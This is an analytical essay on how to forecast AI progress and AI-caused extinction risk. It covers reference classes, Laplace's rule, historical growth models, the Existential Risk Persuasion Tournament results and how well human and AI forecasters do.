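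Grace points out that an observer could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so the speed record was bound to jump when rockets could fly that far. A forecast of a discontinuity is therefore easier to assess if the forecaster can name a smooth trend and the threshold it is approaching.

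The 12 trends make up 32% of the total. AI Impacts regards this figure as at best a loose upper limit on the chance that an ordinary technology will jump, because it went looking for sudden advances. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump. If searchers notice 30 of these, along with 64 others that only looked sudden, they will find a jump in 32% of the cases they study, although the true rate is 5%.

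The figure also covers each trend's whole recorded history, which for the height of buildings goes back thousands of years. A trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or 1% per decade. That rate is probably too low for the present, because it averages over many centuries in which technology hardly changed and records were poor.

Forecasters can try to avoid the selection problem by using a list compiled for another purpose. One forecaster took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, judged that 12 had undergone a big jump, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That makes 4 in 50, or 8%. But the entries ranged from robotics to condoms, and a field as broad as robotics has many more chances to contain a jump. It is unclear whether AI should count as one technology or as a whole field. The forecaster then raised the estimate for AI to 30%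 without any formal method, partly because of the language model GPT-3, so most of the final estimate came from the inside view.

Another objection is that smoothness on a graph may not matter to the people affected. European shipbuilders may have seen ships improve gradually, but the Aztecs did not.

### Base rates for extinction caused by AI

AI Impacts' base rate is about the speed of progress, and a technology can advance suddenly without harming anyone. Freitas-Groff looked for base rates of harm and used five reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070.

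| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other species dying out after a more capable one appears | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from existing AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

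The reference class problem also arises within each row. For example, the base rate for extinctions caused by intelligent newcomers depends on which animals count as intelligent newcomers. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans arrived, so if only humans count, the base rate is 50%. If all eight living species of great ape count, the average is 6.25%, because as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven have caused no extinctions. For the 450 or so species of primate, it is 0.11%.

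Freitas-Groff then combined the classes, giving most weight to the effect of intelligent species and the next most to other extinction threats. The ordinary weighted average was about 4%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the odds and takes a root instead of adding, was about 0.03%. The two differ so much because a single high estimate dominates an ordinary average, whereas very low estimates affect a geometric mean as much as very high ones do. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean is about 0.1%.

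Different ways of interpreting and combining the classes give priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff concludes that the danger is more than speculation about tiny probabilities, but that most classes do not support a chance of extinction above one half. A separate calculation, which also used the share of resources that governments and companies control, suggested that AI would control between 5% and 60% of humanity's present resources.

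These figures are rough, as Freitas-Groff stresses, and some contain errors. For example, the published geometric mean for existing AI systems, 0.139%, is higher than the largest estimate used to calculate it. More seriously, the width of the range comes from choices that more data would not settle. Even exact dates for every extinction would not show whether AI is more like a human or more like an average primate.

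### Counting quiet years with Laplace's rule

If an event has never happened in any similar case, its observed frequency is zero, but few people would conclude that it is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to handle this. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far, and asked how confident this person should be that it will rise tomorrow.

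Laplace's rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and begins by regarding every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then shifts the weight towards values that fit the observations. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the probability of success on the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If *n* trials have produced no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next trial will succeed, and a probability of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that at least one of the next *m* trials will.

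Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, applies this rule to AGI and then explains why it fails. The calculation uses only what a person would know if they had been isolated since the field began in 1956 and had heard only how much effort researchers had put in and that AGI had not arrived. If each year counts as a trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the probability of success in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/(64 + 16 + 1), or about 20%.

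The problem with Laplace's rule is that it gives a 50% chance of success before any trials. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The 64 years without AGI that followed are strong evidence against the rule itself. In a discussion of the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson describes someone who starts with a 20% credence that AGI is impossible and 80% in Laplace's rule. By 2020 this person should be over 90% sure that AGI is impossible, and should give it less than a 2% chance of arriving by 2036.

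Davidson's remedy is to choose a more reasonable probability for the first trial. If this is 1/*X*, and one keeps Davidson's preferred rate of learning from failure, the formula becomes

*m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Setting *X* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice of 300 gives 16/379, or 4%, while 1,000 gives about 1.5% and 100 gives about 9%. The prior is "semi-informative" because *X* comes partly from reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and partly from common sense.

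The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power have grown quickly, so counting each percentage increase in either as a trial puts more trials in the coming years. This raises the central estimate from 4% to 8% using researchers and to 15% using computing power. Davidson combines these versions using weights he acknowledges are intuitive, and arrives at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

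One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, calls the method useless because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson responds to this kind of criticism by saying that using the method doesn't require believing in literal trials. The formula is only a convenient way to spread probability over the total amount of effort that AGI might require, and other ways of spreading it give similar results if the inputs are similar.

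The reply is fair, but the method does not account for progress, and this has become a serious weakness. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the version based on calendar years and *X* = 300 will give a probability of 10/379, or 2.6%, that it arrives in the ten years to 2036. The estimate falls because the six years since 2020 count only as six more failures, even though AI advanced enormously during them. Davidson intended the result as a prior for people to update with other evidence, and that evidence now matters far more.

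When people apply the rule to disasters, the result depends just as much on what they count. Freitas-Groff's estimates for threatening inventions use a similar rule, which gives a risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* inventions that did not cause extinction. That is about 6% after seven inventions and 0.6% after 81. Someone who remembers more false alarms will therefore get a lower risk, even though the number of extinctions is zero either way.

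### The agricultural and industrial revolutions

A forecaster who expects AI to transform the whole economy can look for precedents on the same scale, but there are very few. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits three periods of steady exponential growth to two million years of estimated world output. In this fit, output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will double every 6.3 years once the industrial period is fully established.

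Growth in each period was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Hanson assumes that a further transition would resemble the past ones, including the earlier change from the slow growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. If the doubling time shrinks by the same factor as in one of these three transitions, the next economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The timing is less certain, but most of Hanson's methods put the change within about a century.

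The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is misleading. Hanson also tries a simple sum of four exponential curves, which fits the data nearly as well. The same reasoning then gives doubling times between about two and a half weeks and four years. With so few past transitions, the estimate depends more on the choice of curve than on the data.

Hanson tested the models on a period whose outcome is known. Using data only up to 1900, the four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred three-period model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it placed the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020, but it got the new doubling time almost exactly right. This is better evidence than most forecasts of transformation have, but Hanson had already seen the twentieth century when choosing which kinds of curve to fit. The test also concerned the completion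 of a transition already under way rather than the arrival of a new one.

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel (2020) criticizes the data on early economic growth. The essay mainly argues against a rival model, in which the economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, but the criticism of the data applies to Hanson's model too. Records before modern times are so poor that no one can tell whether growth was already accelerating in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. Radiocarbon dating also suggests that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions, which don't show up in a single world total. Garfinkel considers Hanson's three periods the neatest alternative to the rival model, but thinks it more likely that early growth was too irregular for any simple curve to describe.

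Hanson's own sources support this. The figures for world output before modern times are population estimates, converted to output by assuming that most people lived near subsistence. Hanson relies on two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that the data on the early eras are "pretty poor".

David Roodman, who had built a statistical version of the rival model, defended long-run extrapolation in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. He argued that any lasting tendency for bigger economies to grow faster is enough for growth to run away, even if the growth rate does not rise in exact proportion to the size of the economy. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and reported that the economy of 1820 was rather larger than his model predicted. But growth in episodes is no reassurance, because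 Hanson's episodic model also predicts an explosion.

The farming and industrial revolutions show that the growth rate of the world economy can rise greatly and stay high, which someone who had only seen the farming era might have thought impossible. They are much weaker evidence of when this will happen again. They are also poor precedents for a change within months, because farming populations grew for several thousand years before farming dominated the world economy, and the industrial transition is still incomplete by Hanson's reckoning.

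### Whether any class fits extinction by AI

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no reference class can supply a usable probability of extinction by AI. They accept that choosing a reference class always involves judgment, and that extinction by AI differs from other cases only in degree. A coin's past tosses are an excellent guide to its next toss. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is good enough for setting prices. Reference classes are less reliable for political events, and far less reliable still for extinction by AI.

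Philip Tetlock has defended using reference classes to forecast events that look unique. A Greek exit from the eurozone in 2015 would have been the first by any country, but Tetlock points out that it belonged to the class of failed negotiations, and to the narrower classes of countries leaving international agreements and of forced currency conversions. He takes the same view of surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

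Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a Greek exit was much less unusual than extinction by AI. Greece was negotiating with other states, as states had done many times before. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

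Defenders of forecasting reply that a rough reference class is better than none, and that people use reference classes whether or not they admit it. Governments have to judge whether a crisis might turn nuclear, even though only one war has involved nuclear weapons and there have been only a few close calls. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, but one too vague for others to compare with their own. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, but deciding whether to treat AI the same way requires some view of how likely each is.

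Both sides have a point, because they apply different standards. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a number can justify restricting what people do, and argue that a government in a liberal democracy needs reasons it can explain to the people it restricts. A prior that ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 does not meet that standard. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise or to help private decision-makers.

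Rough reference classes constrain the estimate only to the extent that someone can argue they share the cause of the danger. If none of them does, their base rates do not bracket the answer, any more than the crash rates of cars and bicycles bracket that of a spacecraft. Freitas-Groff argues that the comparison with other species does involve a shared cause, because most reasons for fearing superhuman AI concern intelligence in general. One such reason is the idea that intelligent agents will seek resources whatever their goals are. If that is right, it should hold for intelligent animals too, so their history is a partial test of it. Their history does not test the reasons that are specific to AI, including the fact that humans design it.

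### Mathematics as a precedent for AI research

AI's own recent history offers a closer comparison. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) treats mathematics as a preview of what will happen when AI systems take over AI research. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

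AI advanced fastest in the parts of mathematics where it could check its answers. It made progress there through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring subjects. The comparison depends on AI research rewarding the same abilities, and Patel thinks much of it does. As an example, he cites an AI researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier because the ingredients were already known.

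The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that this matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, and a proof is valuable mostly for the ideas it leads to, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work.

Whether AI research belongs in the same class depends partly on how well anyone can check its results. A computer can often check whether a proof is valid. One critic argues that in AI the hard part is finding a measure that systems can improve on without gaming it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel proposes several such measures, including how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game and how well it predicts text it has not seen.

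The last of these, the pretraining loss, is easy to measure, but OpenAI's record shows that it does not always track ability. A system could therefore get better at predicting text without gaining much of what makes models useful. Patel answers that real breakthroughs show up on many measures at once, as with the transformer, which was designed for translation but also proved good at generating images.

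The comparison also depends on how quickly and cheaply each field can test ideas. A system can try many proofs cheaply, but testing an idea for training a large model may take a long and expensive run. AI research is much more like mathematics if small experiments reliably predict what works at full size.

Patel chose mathematics after AI had succeeded there, which is the same selection problem that AI Impacts faced. Across all the work people have tried to give to AI, rapid takeover is still rare. Patel says that current models are still worse than humans at almost everything and cannot replace his video editor. The narrower class of fields with quick, reliable checking is more promising because its definition does not depend on AI having succeeded. To estimate a base rate from it, someone would have to list those fields first, including the ones where AI had made little progress, and then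 count how many it had mastered.

Even a perfect match would support only half of the forecast, because mathematics is a precedent for AI becoming very good at a subject, but not for what follows when the subject is AI itself and each advance helps to produce the next. Patel expects this feedback to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he needs other evidence for that. He cites a finding by METR, the evaluation organisation, that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks is twice as fast as a year ago, mostly because of its use of AI. This shows that the feedback has begun, but not how far it will go.

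People who know the recent history of AI well still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

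## Whether accuracy on other questions carries over

When well-informed people disagree as widely as Erdil and Kokotajlo do, people naturally ask which of them has been right about other things. Like Croesus's trust in Delphi, this assumes that the new questions are similar enough to the old ones for the same skill to work. That assumption needs evidence, but writers often state a view on it without testing it. For example, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, says in its review of earlier work that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others.

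The closest thing to a test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose organisers asked the same people for forecasts that would resolve within a few years and for forecasts of human extinction. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run it, gives the case for trusting superforecasters and the case for trusting specialists in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *#200* (2024). Superforecasters have proved accurate in ordinary times, but specialists may be the better guide if a field is changing so fast that only people at its frontier understand it.

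### How the tournament worked

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate change or catastrophic risk. Everyone estimated the chance that various dangers would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of the risk from AI had covered outcomes ranging from annoyance to human extinction. Participants also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024.

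The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the last, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout and wrote more than five million words.

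The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. For distant questions, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. They also gave cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates.

These were the median forecasts for 2100. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the specialists are those who work on that danger.

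| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | about 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |

Months of discussion barely changed this. The groups moved more on extinction caused by AI than on most questions, with the superforecasters going from 0.5% to 0.38% and the specialists from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight even on this change, because participants influenced one another and AI was in the news at the time.

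### Why the two groups did not converge

People who reason perfectly and share all their evidence should move closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when they faced little risk of an embarrassing result. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. These results fit the explanation, although someone who expects a threshold to be crossed only in the distant future would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

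Participants offered more mundane reasons. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part. He thought that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions and should have given most of the time to a few central disagreements. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the specialists he met. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which meant that many of the people with something to teach had left.

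The specialists were also unusual in that about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks more seriously than most people do, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But selection may also have worked in the other direction. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the risks were not real, and he suspects that some of the most worried specialists were too busy with prevention work to spend fifty hours on forecasts.

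The superforecasters and specialists gave nearly the same answer on asteroids, and similar ones on how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies and how much the planet would warm, so neither group was simply more pessimistic about everything. Astral Codex Ten observes that the groups agreed where there were clear past data and disagreed about things that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics. A superforecaster's record is therefore least useful where the evidence is good, because specialists reach the same number anyway. The choice between the groups matters most for unprecedented events, where the record is hardest to apply.

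### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were nearly equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

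However, individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast of many participants improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities. Such scores can therefore mislead when used to judge forecasts of sudden change, because someone who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen scores very well until something unusual happens.

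Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The questions covered three standard tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Here are the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
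| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On climate technology, the forecasters erred in the opposite direction, expecting too much change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists were closer on AI and the superforecasters were closer on climate technology, but the superforecasters expected less change in both cases. Two technologies are too few to be sure, but the superforecasters' record may owe a good deal to this habit, which makes forecasts more accurate on most subjects but less accurate on one that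 is changing abruptly.

### What a near-zero correlation means

The Institute also checked whether the participants who were most accurate on the resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore barely helps in choosing between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

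This result compares forecasters' short-run accuracy with their opinions about long-run risk, so it doesn't show that skill fails to carry over. Showing that would require comparing short-run accuracy with long-run accuracy, which nobody will know for decades. Suppose that the true risk lies in the middle of the range, that skilled forecasters come close to it, and that unskilled ones miss equally often on either side. Skill then carries over very well, but the correlation is zero because accurate forecasters are no more or less worried on average than inaccurate ones.

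Noise could also hide a real relationship. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill, which multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, about the smallest that would be statistically significant with 169 participants.

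Another difficulty is that people who disagreed about the long run mostly agreed about the short run. The third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried gave similar short-run forecasts. For this reason, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, before anyone had scored the questions, that he expected a muddled result. He called it "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years of outcomes would settle who was right. If two views predict the same events, the likelihood ratio between them stays near 1 whatever happens, as it does for quiet years under a threshold hypothesis.

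Some of the questions that resolve in 2030 may separate the groups better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the specialists by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 to 0.91) if he doesn't.

### AI progress since 2025

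The Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with what happened. These are some of the examples in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

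| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | Todd, who was more optimistic than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the panel's average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
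| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists estimated the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for specialists and 3.5 for superforecasters, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to both year-end medians.

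The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize). Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

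In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd says it appears to be correct, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in November a mathematician at Anthropic announced that they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude.

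Todd attributes the fact that his forecasts were too slow to several mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the shape of the curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. In mathematics, he expected a wider gap than there was between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. Forecasting halfway between two trends is usually prudent, and a good general forecaster might well have done the same, because choosing the right trend required knowledge of AI.

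Todd estimates that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI specialists did better. The heads of AI companies were almost the only people who were too optimistic, and only slightly. This doesn't show that they are the best forecasters of AI, because they have a commercial reason to promise rapid progress and would probably have promised it in a slow decade too. Similarly, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough in mathematics, in July 2025, but one bold prediction that comes true is weak evidence of skill.

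Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Most expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had little.

### One failure or many

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to break down, but reports that some experts see no problem to explain. How much these misses count against forecasters' judgment about AI depends largely on how many separate failures they represent.

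Test scores, revenue and mathematical proofs all depend on how fast AI improves, so if it improves faster than expected, forecasts of all of them will be too low. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to fast progress, in which case each of ten quantities has a 90% chance of exceeding some high level, and an 80% chance to slow progress, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each quantity then has a 26% chance overall. If the quantities were independent, nine or more would exceed the level about once in 24,000 tries. Because they share a cause, it happens about 15% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have such a run of misses.

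The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude about specialists and superforecasters from the four AI results in the XPT. The specialists gave each outcome two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, they would multiply the odds favoring the specialists' view over the superforecasters' by about 65, the product of the four ratios. If all four depended on a single fact about the speed of progress, the factor would be closer to 3.

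This excuse is more convincing for forecasts made at the same time than for those made one after another. After the first surprise, a good forecaster should expect faster progress, and later forecasts should miss in both directions. Yet forecasts were too low in 2022, in 2025, and again in the spring and summer of 2026, when the earlier misses were common knowledge. These rounds aren't fully independent either, because progress may have sped up between them. They still count as several failures, though far fewer than the number of questions.

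The order in which questions resolve exaggerates the pattern. If someone predicts that AI will reach a milestone in 2035 and it does so in 2026, the mistake is visible at once, but if someone predicts 2027 and it takes until 2035, the mistake won't be visible until 2027 has passed. The early results therefore contain too many forecasts that were too slow. Questions with a fixed date, such as the score on a test at the end of 2025, don't have this bias, and forecasters also guessed too low on those.

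Forecasters have started to correct themselves. In 2025, superforecasters on the panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 at 7.50 on a ten-point scale. By spring 2026 the same people had raised that to 7.89, roughly twice the increase among specialists. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median specialist does. This willingness to revise is part of what made them superforecasters, and it helps a lot when a change builds up over several years, but it would help much less with a change that arrives all at once.

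The misses are also weaker evidence about extinction than about progress. In the XPT, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060 and the median specialist by 2046, but they disagreed much more about the consequences. The specialists gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction caused by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the specialists' estimate without that assumption. Correcting the superforecasters' dates is therefore a reason to raise their estimate of the risk, but not necessarily as far as the specialists' figure. The rest of the gap concerns what people and AI systems would do after advanced AI arrives, which test scores have not settled.

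### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best humans, so the question of transfer applies to them too. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this parity on ForecastBench, a test that takes some questions from regular data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems had matched superforecasters on the data questions by May 2026. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above superforecasters on the market questions for the first time. The Institute considers this significant because market questions often call for judgment about one-off events.

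Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how novel those events were. One of the Institute's examples was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which a sports database can help answer. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, also objects to how the human forecasts were made. They came from individuals who worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated them, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often.

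The most serious objection is that a system can score well on other questions by copying. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) recomputed the market scores as of 11 August and found that none of the 527 forecasters reliably beat the price and 442 did worse than it. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the median superforecaster. Copying works well when a crowd has already worked out a sensible price, but for an unprecedented event there may be no such crowd to copy.

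Evidence from other contests is less open to this objection. In Wilson's series of matches on Metaculus, the best bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, before the near-tie that summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition, although de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says its results are more like those of exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, finds that no claim of parity has yet been tested rigorously enough to rule out luck or leakage, in which a system finds the answer to a past question in its data.

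De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says the systems do so well because they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates and detailed analysis, and can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville's explanation also gives reason to doubt that the systems will do as well on unprecedented events, which offer few documents to read and no agreed base rate. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters similarly say that AI does well when data are plentiful and struggles with geopolitical questions when data are sparse.

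No one yet knows how quickly the systems' skill falls off on stranger questions. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Researchers there are now trying out forecasts of Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can load a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what difference it makes. Games like this could show how much less accurate a forecaster is on questions about cause and effect than on ordinary ones. They are less informative about discontinuities, because every game follows the same rules.

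AI progress is the one unusual subject on which AI forecasters already have some record, and they made the same error as human forecasters about the Millennium problems. Treating agreement between the two groups as independent confirmation is therefore risky, because both may be relying on the same past trends and AI systems can also read what the humans have written.

### From technical trends to politics

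Some people foresaw much of AI's recent progress, but Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that their record on technology does not extend to politics. ("Alpha" is investors' slang for an edge over the market.) In Nardo's view, these forecasters succeeded mostly by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs and believing the result even when it sounded like science fiction. Forecasters have no such line to extend when predicting whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

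The main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He correctly expected language models to become chatbots, then to reason by writing notes to themselves, and then to work as agents. His estimate of the computing power used for the largest training run of 2024 was also good. But he expected AI to produce a surge of propaganda, change people's political views and help split the internet into ideological camps, and he now accepts that he was largely wrong about propaganda and persuasion. Nardo finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would bring its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

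This sample is small and mostly from one author, and someone had to decide afterwards which predictions counted as hits. Kokotajlo says the surge in propaganda did happen, but less than he had feared, so a more generous judge might give him some credit. Many of the political predictions were also about AI's effects on society, which may be harder to predict than ordinary politics. But the count is not the only support for Nardo's explanation, since a method that extends smooth trends cannot work where there are none.

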